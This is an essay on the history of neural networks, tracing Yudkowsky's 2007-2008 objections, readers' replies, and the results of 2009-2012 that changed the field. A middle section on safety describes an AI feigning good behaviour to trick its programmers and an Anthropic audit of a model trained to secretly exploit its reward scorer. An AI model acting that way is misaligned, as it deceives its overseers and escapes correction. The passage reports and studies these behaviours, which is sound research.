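Another example came from a conference the day before, where someone told Yudkowsky that Google's translation program was a triumph for the anti-logical side because it translated Arabic without anyone on the team speaking it. Yudkowsky replied that, as far as he knew, the program used well-understood Bayesian methods, and that the team's ignorance of Arabic mattered no more than Deep Blue's programmers being poor at chess. Peter Norvig of Google, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was also there, so Yudkowsky asked him about it. Norvig said the team had started with a real Bayesian calculation and then taken a couple of steps away from it. Yudkowsky remarked that it probably hadn't been the real calculation anyway, since such programs treat some things as independent when they are not. Norvig borrowed the punchline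 of an old joke, replying that they had established what kind of algorithm it was and were now haggling over the price.

Yudkowsky was right that the program did not fit the supposed divide, but he does not report why the team took those steps. If it took them because the translations got better, Google was already putting results ahead of theory, as people who train neural networks usually do.

One commenter thought he had dismissed the divide too quickly. The commenter recalled that in the 1980s "neural networks" had stood for continuous mathematics in general, and that most AI researchers neither learned such mathematics nor wanted to see it in their papers. By this account, the cultural divide was real, even if the two sides did not cover every possible method.

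### Arguments from likeness to the brain

Earlier in 2008, in a post on surface analogies and deep causes, Yudkowsky had written that an artificial neuron is about as similar to a real one as a ball bearing is to a foot. A computer chip adds, he wrote, because its designer understood addition and could prove that the circuit would carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. If the chip gives 5 for 2 + 2, the designer can look for the faulty step, but someone who builds a big network hoping it will think has no such step to look for when it doesn't.

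On 18 November 2008 he returned to the subject in a post on failure by analogy, where he proposed testing any argument about the future by asking how shocked you would be entitled to feel if its conclusion turned out false. An astronomer could fairly be outraged if Mercury moved to the orbit of Mars, but someone who had argued that house prices would not fall next year because they had not fallen for twenty years would have no right to outrage if they fell. He classed arguments from analogy with the one about house prices. Inventors who built machines with flapping wings had copied a conspicuous feature of birds, and their machines stayed on the ground. He suggested that the brain might owe its abilities to the long pressure of natural selection on its design, and might be made of neurons only because evolution had nothing better to work with.

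This is a sound reply to people who had no other argument, but it goes too far if it means that the brain is no evidence at all. The brain shows that at least one very large collection of simple, connected units can learn to be intelligent, and most other designs had no such example. His favourite comparison also gives a reason to try larger networks. If worms and people are both made of neurons, much of the difference between them must lie in how many neurons they have and how those neurons are connected. Hinton's group had drawn a similar conclusion in 2006, when it compared its digit network with a speck of mouse cortex.

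Several readers complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, and one asked who had ever expected a network to become intelligent merely because it was big and complicated. Yudkowsky replied that a company called Artificial Development had received millions of dollars for a project based on that expectation, and that such thinking had been popular in the 1980s. He conceded that many good AI researchers understood that gradient descent was not magic and that it suited some problems and not others. He said he had "nothing but respect" for them and for people who modelled real neurons in order to understand them.

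By his own account, then, his opponents were enthusiasts from outside the field, journalists, and the founders of small projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), not researchers like Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. *Failure By Affective Analogy*, posted later the same day, mocks their vocabulary. In their slogans, networks are decentralized "just like democracies", and everything flexible, parallel or creative is good.

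### Building without understanding

That post ends with a much bolder claim: "if I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't." Yudkowsky developed it on 7 December 2008 in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which opens with a conversation he had with a man with no technical training. The man thinks neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky tells him that ignorance is a fact about the person who is ignorant, so it cannot be what makes the network work.

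He then lists five plans that have one thing in common, namely that they let people believe they can build AI without knowing how intelligence works:

1. Buy a computer as fast as the brain and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the Internet to become complex enough to be intelligent.
3. Enter a huge number of common-sense facts into a program.
4. Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
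5. Evolve an intelligence by simulated natural selection.

His argument is spread over several posts. In order, it runs roughly like this:

- **Premise 1:** Few of all possible designs would be intelligent.
- **Premise 2:** A builder who does not understand intelligence cannot trace, step by step, how a design will produce it.
- **Premise 3:** Without such an account, the builder's remaining reasons for hope, such as likeness to the brain or the failure of rival methods, are worth very little.
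- **Conclusion:** The builder should expect to fail.

He supports this by citing the broken promises of AI since the 1950s and the alchemists, who worked for centuries without knowing about atoms.

The third premise is flawed because it leaves out the best reason a builder can have, a record of measured results. On LessWrong, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, put the post up for discussion again, and the commenter buybuydandavis objected, "You can build things you don't understand." The commenter added that machine learning did so routinely, with better results than other methods, and that Yudkowsky was entitled to his preferences but was stating them as certainties.

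This objection relied only on facts available by 2008. Banks had used LeCun's cheque reader since the mid-1990s. LeCun understood the training procedure and could count the network's errors, but nobody had written down the rules by which it recognized a 7. The questions Breiman asked in 1995 about why such networks worked so well still had no agreed answer in 2008.

The Wright brothers, Yudkowsky's favourite example, fit the objection better than they fit his argument. He wrote that they calculated that their plane would fly before it flew, and that the calculation did not mention birds. But it depended heavily on measurement. The standard formula was

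lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

where k is a constant for air and C depends on the shape of the wing and its angle. The brothers could not derive C from theory. They built a wind tunnel, tried many small wings in it, and used the values they measured. They knew what to measure and how to use the answer, which is a kind of understanding, but well short of a theory of why each shape performed as it did. Researchers who test a network on examples it has never seen are in a similar position.

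Yudkowsky could have replied that a program that reads cheques is not a mind. In 2008 researchers had no equivalent of a wind tunnel for testing designs for general intelligence, and nobody knew whether success with digits would extend to reasoning or planning. This is a good answer, but it supports a weaker conclusion than his. It shows that a builder had no good reason to be confident of success, but not how likely failure was.

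He weakened the argument further by granting that plans 4 and 5 would eventually work, though evolving an intelligence might take a computer the size of the Moon. One of his readers, Keenan (2008), wrote in *How difficult is Artificial Intelligence?* that the problem of building intelligence had already been solved, "and the one who solved it was a moron", meaning evolution. So understanding is not strictly necessary, and the question is how much computing power it would take to replace it.

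Backpropagation matters a great deal to that question because it replaces trial and error by calculating which way to adjust every weight at once. Three weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had described random changes as the "truly stupid" way to train a network, and backpropagation as the brilliant idea that replaced it. He believed that blind search would succeed with enough computing power and that gradient descent was vastly more efficient, but he did not connect these beliefs and ask what gradient descent might do with a computer much smaller than the Moon. The answer was unknown in 2008, since gradient descent might have stalled on hard problems however large the computer. But his 2002 remark about gradients and computing power had posed the question the right way.

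He did not include Plan 1 among the plans he said would eventually work. This omission is the closest his 2008 posts come to doubting what neural networks could do, although he also wrote that belief in such plans is "not necessarily false". In hindsight, Plan 1 resembles what happened more than any other plan on his list.

The maxim also conflicts with other advice in *Failure By Affective Analogy*. Yudkowsky advises people to say 60% when their information is good enough to be right six times out of ten. A builder with information that good still doesn't know that the design will work, so the maxim implies that it will fail, even though the builder should give it a 60% chance of success. Yudkowsky does say that the maxim needs "various obvious caveats", and it makes more sense as a warning against wishful thinking than as a forecast.

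Robin Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on similar points for over a year. In a November 2007 discussion of brain emulation (the plan to copy a brain into a computer), Yudkowsky asked whether anyone in the history of technology had first reproduced a useful effect by imitating biology at a low level without understanding how it worked. In *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, Hanson (2007) wrote that he knew of no important case and agreed that this should give people pause. But he pointed out that engineers copy complex devices, and companies copy one another's procedures, without fully understanding them, and that people copy software to new machines because they care only about what it does.

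Commenting on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Hanson wrote that some systems may be just "a mass of details", and that mastering them means mastering the details. He asked how often great insights occur and how many AI would need, and did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether such insights exist and how soon people will find them are separate questions. They are, but Hanson was worried about both. Hanson's worry also resembles Yudkowsky's own complaint in 2002 that AI researchers kept looking for one simple principle. Another commenter expected that building AI would involve a lot of parameter tweaking that nobody understood.

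Hanson did not champion neural networks either. He expected brain emulation to come first. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky was surprised that Hanson did not dismiss Cyc, the best-known attempt to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and took this as a sign that they had extremely different pictures of how intelligence works.

### Who was missing, and what his readers told him

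None of the six blog posts from 2007 and 2008 mentions SVMs, deep belief networks, Hinton, LeCun or Bengio, though readers brought up SVMs and Hinton in the comments. The newest idea about neural networks that Yudkowsky explains is backpropagation, which he dates to 1974, though he notes in passing that there are cleverer ways to train them. He writes that such networks usually had three layers. Someone who read only these posts would not have learned of any developments in the field since the 1980s.

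His best-known scornful phrase also comes from a comment. A reader who signed as Marvin Minsky wrote under the November 2008 post that Yudkowsky had evidently not read *Perceptrons* and had been "sucked in by propaganda" for neural networks. The reader said that they could not, for example, tell whether a picture shows one connected object or several. The reader claimed that a network without loops would need about as many layers as the picture has points, but admitted having no decent proof. The reader added that connectionists kept quiet about such failures, perhaps for fear of losing their investors.

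Yudkowsky answered that he had never said the book was wrong. He was not surprised that nobody had trained a network to do this task, because most networks detect local features and connectedness is a property of the whole picture. Defending himself against the charge of being too kind to neural networks, he added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

The comment may well be genuine. In a recorded interview, Minsky complains in similar terms of a "false rumor" that a new way of training had overcome the limits he found, and says the rumor stopped people from studying networks with many layers and no loops. But the claim about layers is wrong if any unit may connect to any other. For a picture of 32 by 32 points (1,024 in all), the first layers mark which neighbouring points are both filled in. Each further round joins pairs of paths end to end and so doubles the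 distance covered, which means ten rounds are enough for the longest possible path. With two layers per round, that makes about 20 layers rather than 1,000. However, each round needs about a billion units, so nobody could have built or trained such a network in 2008.

A reader called Jed Harris offered a more useful correction in a comment on the December post. Harris (2008) agreed that people did make the arguments Yudkowsky described, but said that the research community had outgrown most of them. According to Harris, "neural networks" had for a while been another name for statistical learning, then serious researchers had taken up statistical learning directly, and SVMs had been fashionable a few years earlier. He asked for Yudkowsky's opinion of the best current work, such as that of Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun at Stanford and the papers from the last couple of NIPS conferences. He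 added that the "Neural" in NIPS was "just a fossil" and shouldn't put Yudkowsky off.

Yudkowsky's reply was friendly. He had met Thrun, whom he considered smart but "not quite Bayesian-to-the-uttermost-core", and had not met the others. He agreed that much of AI had moved far beyond the old days, praised Russell and Norvig's textbook, and called statistical learning "cool". He valued it because researchers could often say what kind of regularity a method assumed and exploited. AGI projects, by contrast, still trusted mysterious algorithms, he thought.

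Harris had included a link to the materials of the 2007 NIPS conference, where Hinton had taught his tutorial on deep belief networks. Harris recommended the conference as proof that the field had left neural networks behind, though the link led to evidence of their revival. He was well informed and was trying to bring Yudkowsky up to date, but he passed on the prevailing opinion.

In the comments on another 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't think general AI was "hardware-constrained at all", and that just making proper use of a billion operations per second would be a tremendous challenge. A reader there recommended Hinton's work on Boltzmann machines to a commenter called Aron, who was interested in hardware. Aron answered that he had already programmed restricted Boltzmann machines for the Netflix Prize, and that graphics cards had made his learning programs 20 to 100 times faster.

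Yudkowsky asked how much this speed had reduced the error of the predictions. Aron replied that the best methods did improve with more parameters, but with massively diminishing returns. He did not imagine anyone would run a stack of Boltzmann machines on a giant computer and "finally" have a friend. The exchange shows that Yudkowsky had at least heard of the method by the end of 2008. He believed that computers were already fast enough for AI, so he had little reason to care about a technique that was gaining mainly from faster hardware.

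In February 2008 an outsider writing on the blog Educating Silicon saw more value in the same material, and recommended Hinton's talk at Google, the NIPS tutorial and the workshop. The writer agreed that most of the machine learning community had effectively abandoned neural networks, but found some of Hinton's results "stunning" and thought a high place on the Netflix leaderboard suggested that the approach worked on more than toy problems.

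## The separate objection that neural networks are opaque and unsafe

In 2006 Yudkowsky worried that people who did not understand intelligence might succeed in building it, though in December 2008 he told them to expect to fail. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains why he thought neural networks were unsuitable for building a safe AI. The chapter came out in an Oxford book on global catastrophes, but the draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) is dated 31 August 2006, and he was defending its argument by email that June. The safety objection is therefore older than his blog posts of 2007 and 2008.

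### Powerful techniques that nobody can make safe

Yudkowsky's aim was "Friendly AI", his term for AI with reliably good goals. He writes in the chapter that neural networks "have grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades", a much more generous assessment than his jibes about marketing. But he objects that they are opaque, because the user doesn't know how a network reaches its decisions and can't easily find out.

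In what he calls the nightmare scenario, people can combine mature, powerful and public AI techniques into an AI with bad goals, but anyone who wants a Friendly one has to redo three decades of work. He compares this to the Y2K problem, which was expensive to fix because earlier programmers had not foreseen what later users would need.

His standard was high because he expected an advanced AI to rewrite itself many times, and its goals would have to survive every rewrite. A technique that works nearly every time, which is good enough for reading cheques, would not be reliable enough. If each rewrite had a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they were still intact would be about 37% after 1,000 rewrites (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 0.005% after 10,000.

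The 2006 chapter also has a passage on hardware that is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in December 2008. In it, he treats AI that nobody understands as a danger that grows with every generation of computers. The better the computer, he argues, the less its users need to understand in order to build an AI. His extreme case is natural selection, which involved no understanding at all. Faster computers also make it "easier to combine poorly understood techniques that work". He doubts that a thousandfold increase in hardware would produce anything like a thousandfold increase in intelligence, but adds that doubt alone is not reliable without a calculation.

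### The tank detector that learned the weather

Yudkowsky tells a story about the US Army to show what can go wrong inside an opaque network. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon tried it on new photographs, where it did no better than chance. The original photographs of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

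The network could not have classified 100 out of 100 unfamiliar photographs correctly by luck, so it had learned a real difference between the two kinds of photograph. But the test can't show whether that difference was an accident present in both the training and test halves of the data.

The story is almost certainly untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces printed versions back to 1992 and finds that they differ on nearly every detail, including whose tanks they were and whether the network had picked up on the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. One man remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. In *Detecting Tanks*, Kaufman points out that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the story a "legend" in one version but left the word out of another, nearly identical one.

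In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did build a layered network at Philco-Ford to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. At about the same time, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk on detecting tanks with a network. He told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he had suggested after the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* guesses that Fredkin was talking about Kanal and Randall's work, and that people came to treat his suggestion as fact as they repeated it. If so, the story is wrong, because Kanal's group processed its images in a way that removed differences in overall brightness.

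Yudkowsky warned his readers in both 2006 and 2008 that the story might not be true. Classifiers do fail in this way, though less severely than in the story, and the problem is not peculiar to neural networks. In a 2011 test, an SVM trained to detect cars in one collection of photographs fell from 57% to 36% accuracy on another. A 2019 study found that a classifier built on an SVM recognized horses by the copyright notice on the pictures, while the neural network in the same study relied on the horse itself.

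### Bill Hibbard and the smiling faces

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more powerful machines, which would find human happiness rewarding. Yudkowsky used this in his chapter as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smileys if its goal were the output of a neural network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones.

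Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) made two main complaints. The first was that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, the general framework Hibbard had proposed, with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. The second was that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicted itself, because it needed an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

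Yudkowsky replied to the first complaint that the problem was general to supervised learning. A tank detector the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake, which was foolish only relative to what the programmers intended. He replied to the second that a system able to tell two things apart may not classify them as the user wants. A superintelligence would easily see that a smiley differs from a face, but its goal might still count both as smiles.

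Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, a blog post of 24 August, backs this up with a count, which is easier to follow with tiny pictures. A picture made of three black or white pixels can take 8 forms, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting the pictures into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels five of the pictures, 2³ = 8 of those rules still fit. For any unlabelled picture, four of the 8 make it a smile and four do not. The labels alone therefore never settle a new case. The answer depends on the learner's built-in preference for some rules over others, which may not match the user's. For pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

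While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the right rule and the wrong rule lead to the same behaviour. A programmer who could read the rule might catch the mistake in time, but if the AI is opaque, the programmer can only watch its behaviour and finds out too late, when the AI becomes able to make smileys. A commenter on the post raised the worse possibility that a weak AI that wanted smiles in the galaxy would have a strong motive to behave well for the time being and trick its programmers.

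Hibbard had revised his design in 2004, proposing that the machine keep updating its idea of happiness according to whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, since the AI could build tiny loudspeakers that played sounds of approval in place of real people. Hibbard answered that people agree well enough about what a human is, and that a learner rewarded for matching their judgment would come to share it.

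On the charge of contradiction, Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. If programmers fix the classifier early and the rest of the system develops around it, the system can have an accurate model of what they meant and still pursue what the classifier rewards. Hibbard himself no longer wanted to hard-wire the classifier. But he was right that the smiley error is easy to train away, and large networks have since learned to follow human judgment on many everyday categories. Yudkowsky had shown that this kind of failure was possible, though the count of rules gives no probability for it, because real learners do not choose among all the rules at random.

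Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, takes Hibbard's side and adds another argument. He thinks the disaster depends on a logical AI with explicitly stated goals, built to treat its own conclusions as certain. He considers a system closer to a neural network safer, because many weak constraints would shape its goals together and no single faulty definition could control them. As evidence he cites the seven billion human beings who already work this way, but people's good behaviour may owe more to what evolution and upbringing put into their brains than to that general design.

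Both men also doubted what networks could do. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that reinforcement learning was "not, in fact, adequate to intelligence", and Hibbard called feed-forward networks certainly inadequate for it. Hibbard saw that Yudkowsky's doubt was awkward for him, because a method that cannot produce intelligence is no threat, and there is then no reason to argue about whether it is friendly.

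### Opaque, yet easier to analyse than logic

In his November 2008 post on logical and connectionist AI, Yudkowsky wrote that he would even call a neural network "more analyzable" than a logic program, which seems to contradict the chapter.

The two statements are about different things. A logic program of the old kind might contain the line Human(Socrates), which looks readable, but the computer would do exactly the same with X17(Y4). The work of deciding that Socrates is human happened in the head of the person who typed the line, where nobody can inspect it. In a network, that work happens on the chip, and anyone can calculate how the output would change if one weight were different. The chapter's complaint is instead that the weights and units carry no labels.

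So he could hold both views without contradiction. Still, if opacity had been his main worry about networks, this post was an obvious place to mention it, and he praised them instead. The post mentions safety in an aside about people who think it is too early to work on Friendly AI, but it does not connect safety with neural networks.

### Safety reasons and capability reasons in 2007 and 2008

Some of Yudkowsky's readers now hold that his real objection was always safety. They point to the conversation that opens *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, where he does not deny that networks solve problems but says that not knowing how they do it is bad. Even if such an AI worked, he says, "For all you knew, the AI would go out and slaughter orphans."

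That is a safety reason, but the rest of the post argues that such projects will fail. *Artificial Addition*, a parable from November 2007 about people who try to build a calculator without knowing what addition is, makes the same argument. One of them hopes to train a neural network to do arithmetic without understanding how the network does it. Yudkowsky means this to sound hopeless and doesn't suggest that it might be dangerous.

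These are the reasons he gave against neural networks in nine texts:

| Text | Safety | Capability or hype |
|---|---|---|
| The risk chapter (drafted in 2006, published in 2008) | Opaque, and unsuited to Friendly AI | None; grants that networks have grown in power |
| Post on thinking "outside the box", October 2007 | None | An old idea that has not produced general intelligence |
| *Artificial Addition*, November 2007 | None | Imitation without understanding fails |
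| Post on surface analogies, 2008 | None | Likeness to neurons proves nothing |
| *Magical Categories*, August 2008 | Learns the wrong goal from examples | An aside about chess |
| Post on logical and connectionist AI, November 2008 | None | Marketing; calls the lack of success so far inconclusive |
| *Failure by Analogy*, November 2008 | None | Likeness to the brain is a weak argument |
| *Failure By Affective Analogy*, November 2008 | None | A design that its builder does not understand will not work |
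| *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, December 2008 | One short passage | The main argument |

Only three of the nine give a safety reason. The aside in *Magical Categories* is also a doubt about capability. Yudkowsky asks why nobody makes a chess program by showing a neural network examples of winning and losing games, and answers that AI turned out not to be that simple.

The safety objection was sincere, and it was on record before the mockery began, so it was not an excuse he invented after networks succeeded. But it does not explain the other six texts, where he argued about whether networks were new or would work. Someone who followed only the blog in 2007 and 2008 would mostly have read that networks were overrated.

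### The same complaint in medicine and lending

Others had described neural networks as opaque before Yudkowsky did. Fraser (1998), in a popular telling of the tank story, called any trained network with more than a few dozen neurons "virtually impossible to analyze". A computer science textbook of 2003 put the limit at 10 to 20 neurons and reported that many people hesitated to rely on something nobody could fully understand. Its examples of networks in use included sales forecasting, risk management and facial recognition.

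Opacity was a practical nuisance in these settings, as in medicine. A bank may have to show that it did not turn down a borrower because of race or address. When people on a mailing list about computer risks discussed "neural redlining" in 1994, the researcher Fernando Pereira pointed out that any model trained on data had the same problem, including Bayesian models and decision trees. He added that nobody had settled how to certify such models or what legal standing they had.

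The remedy in these cases was to use a simpler model or keep a person in charge of the decision. Neither helps if the system is more capable than the people who check it, which was the case Yudkowsky had in mind. In 2006 he could find hardly any technical work on that problem, though he named one exception, the 2003 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which has a section on the ethics and risks of AI. The observation about opacity was already common knowledge, but the fear of catastrophe came from his own small circle.

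### What researchers can now read from a network

Language models have since learned to add from text without their makers knowing how, and researchers later worked out how they do it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network approximates the sum, while another computes the last digit, 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the process the team had traced.

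The team did this by building a substitute for parts of the network, made of features that are each active on only a few kinds of input and so are easier to name. They then switched off or replaced features in the original model to check that the output changed as expected. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations covered only part of the computation.

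Simpler tools can answer narrower questions. A team at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a plain linear classifier, applied to the activity inside a language model, was very good at detecting users' harmful intentions and did better than classifiers built on features like Anthropic's. But such a classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can learn the wrong cue, as the tank detector did in the legend.

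The closest thing to a test of Yudkowsky's worry is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), another Anthropic study. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. Searching the training data helped the successful teams a great deal, so their result does not show that they could have found the aim from the weights alone.

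## From speech recognition to ImageNet: the results that changed the field's mind, 2009 to 2012

The deep networks of 2006 to 2008 had mostly beaten their rivals by small margins, or on tests that their own supporters had built. In the next four years, networks won on tests that other people had set, in some cases by wide margins. The table gives error rates:

| Published | Test | Neural network | Score to beat |
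|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Handwritten Arabic words | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| 2009 | Speech sounds in sentences read aloud (TIMIT) | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| 2010 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.35% | 0.39% |
| August 2011 | German traffic signs | 0.5% | 1.2% (people) |
| August 2011 | Words in telephone calls (Switchboard) | 18.5% | 27.4% |
| October 2012 | Photographs of 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% |

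### Reading Arabic without knowing Arabic

Alex Graves and Jürgen Schmidhuber adapted LSTM, the network with units that preserve the error signal, to read images of handwriting. Their network scanned each image from all four corners, so its output at any point could depend on everything around that point.

In joined-up writing, it is hard to tell where one letter ends and the next begins. The network therefore gave a probability for each letter, and for "no letter" (written here as a dash), at every step along the line. A simple rule turned a sequence of these labels into a word by merging repeats and then deleting the dashes, so both "c-aa-t" and "cc-a-t" became "cat". Training raised the total probability of all the sequences that gave the right word, so nobody had to mark the boundaries between letters.

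Graves and Schmidhuber's network beat the winner of a 2007 Arabic handwriting contest on the contest's data, although neither of them understood Arabic. In 2009 networks of the same design won three contests at the main conference on document analysis, in Arabic, French and Farsi, without special rules for any of the languages. But neural networks had been good at reading handwriting since the 1990s, so the wins gave sceptics in other subfields little reason to change their minds.

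### Speech

A speech recognizer of the time cut a recording into short frames, one every hundredth of a second, and described each with a few dozen numbers. A mixture of Gaussian bell curves estimated how well those numbers fitted each speech sound. A hidden Markov model, a simple graphical model for sequences, then found the most likely string of sounds.

In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the bell curves with a deep belief network. It took in several neighbouring frames at once and gave a probability for each of 183 fragments of speech sounds. They tested it on TIMIT, where the error rate is

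(wrong sounds + missing sounds + extra sounds) / sounds in the correct transcript

The record they beat dated from 1998, but their margin was small and TIMIT contains only a few hours of clear speech, so a sceptic could reasonably wait for a harder test. According to Understanding AI, Hinton's group had trained a speech network on Nvidia graphics cards, and he told a thousand machine learning researchers at a conference that year to buy some. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, and the company refused.

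Two years later, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft tried the harder test, Switchboard, which consists of telephone calls between strangers who mumble, interrupt each other and change their minds mid-sentence. They trained a network with seven hidden layers on 309 hours of calls. The network chose among 9,304 fragments of sound, each defined partly by the sounds before and after it. It made a third fewer errors than a carefully trained system that used bell curves.

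They also tested whether the number of layers mattered or only the network's size. On a second set of calls, a network with a single hidden layer of 16,000 units got 22.1% of the words wrong, and one with seven layers of about 2,000 units each got 17.1%. This was better evidence for depth than the parity problem Bengio and LeCun had used in 2007, because it came from a task that companies wanted to solve.

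Google and IBM soon reported similar gains. In November 2012 researchers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and the University of Toronto published a joint overview of the method. By then the main question in speech recognition was how best to use deep networks.

### Old backpropagation on a new graphics card

At Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, a team led by Dan Cireşan asked whether deep networks needed pre-training at all. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained ordinary fully connected networks by plain backpropagation, without pre-training or convolution. They used a graphics card that cost a few hundred dollars and altered all the training digits before each pass, much as Simard and colleagues had done in 2003. These are their results on MNIST:

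| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, four fewer than the previous record holder. A difference of four digits could easily be luck, though Cireşan and colleagues called the result significantly better. More importantly, the simplest kind of deep network had caught up with much more elaborate methods.

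The starting weights probably explain why the fading error signal did not stop a network with nine hidden layers from learning. The team drew them uniformly at random between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a variance of 0.05²/3, or 1/1,200. That is close to the variance Glorot and Bengio recommended in the same year, which was 1/n for layers of n units, or 1/1,000 for this network's layers of 1,000 units.

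The graphics card made training about 40 times faster, so the best network would have needed roughly half a year on an ordinary processor. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their card, a GTX 280, had gone on sale in June 2008, and backpropagation and the distortions were older, so anyone could have run this experiment before the end of that year. But nobody had then published a reason to expect it to work.

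A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues cut the error on MNIST to 0.31% by combining several networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011). By then researchers had little left to learn from MNIST, and the team moved on to photographs.

The German traffic sign contest, run by researchers elsewhere, asked programs to sort small photographs into 43 kinds of sign. Cireşan's team entered a committee of convolutional networks. According to Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), it did twice as well as people, three times as well as the nearest rival network and six times as well as the best method of any other kind. The win over other programs was clear, but the win over people was narrow in scope, since people lost mainly on blurred or dark pictures and the organizers had already cut the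 signs out of the street scenes.

### Units that do not fade

In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio published their tests of the rectifier, the hidden unit that keeps the error signal from fading. On NORB, the photographs of toys, they compared it with the S-shaped tanh unit:

| Hidden units | With pre-training | Without pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 17.7% errors | 19.3% errors |
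| Rectifier | 16.5% errors | 16.4% errors |

Pre-training helped the tanh network but made no real difference to the rectifier network.

### DARPA, Google and a withdrawn paper

DARPA took an interest earlier than most of the field. In April 2009 it asked for proposals for "deeply layered" learning machines to search drone video. The machines were meant to learn concepts such as four-legged mammals from unlabelled images, so that they would then need few labelled examples to recognize a cow. The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* (2009) mocked the plan as a war on livestock.

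According to DARPA's own account, the programme began in 2010 and included researchers from Stanford, New York University and the Université de Montréal. LeCun and his colleague Rob Fergus received $2 million for four years. The programme is evidence that by 2009 an outside funder thought deep learning deserved a serious trial, but not that DARPA expected success, since the agency backs many risky ideas. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) traces graphical models, one of the methods that had displaced neural networks, to earlier research that the agency supported.

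DARPA was right about deep networks but wrong, at least for the next few years, about how well they could learn without labels. Google's best-known network of June 2012, built by a team that included Andrew Ng and Jeff Dean, was based on the same hope. Wikipedia (2014) describes it as a network that learned concepts such as cats only from unlabelled YouTube images. It had about a billion connections and trained on ten million images for three days, using 1,000 computers. After training, one of its units responded strongly to cats' faces.

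The team also trained the network further, using labels, to sort photographs into some 22,000 categories. This was a better test of its usefulness than the cat result that made headlines. The network classified 15.8% of the photographs correctly, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier method. That was a large improvement, but it still got most of them wrong, and few laboratories had access to 1,000 computers.

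Many computer vision researchers remained unconvinced. In early 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from CVPR, the field's leading conference, and explained why in an angry letter to the organizers. The paper was about scene parsing, which means labelling every pixel of a photograph as road, sky, person and so on. In the submitted work, Farabet, Couprie and colleagues (2012), in *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, describe a system that works in four steps:

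1. A convolutional network processes the picture at several sizes with the same weights, which gives every pixel a description of both its details and its surroundings.
2. A separate program divides the picture into segments, from tiny patches up to the whole scene.
3. A small network estimates which kinds of object each segment contains.
4. For each pixel, the program picks the surrounding segment that seems to contain the least mixture of objects, and uses its label.

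The system set records on three standard data sets and was about ten times as fast as its competitors. The reviewers faulted the paper because the system learned its features instead of using hand-designed ones. LeCun wrote that he could not answer the reviews without insulting the reviewers, and said he would stop submitting to vision conferences. The paper appeared that June at ICML, a machine learning conference.

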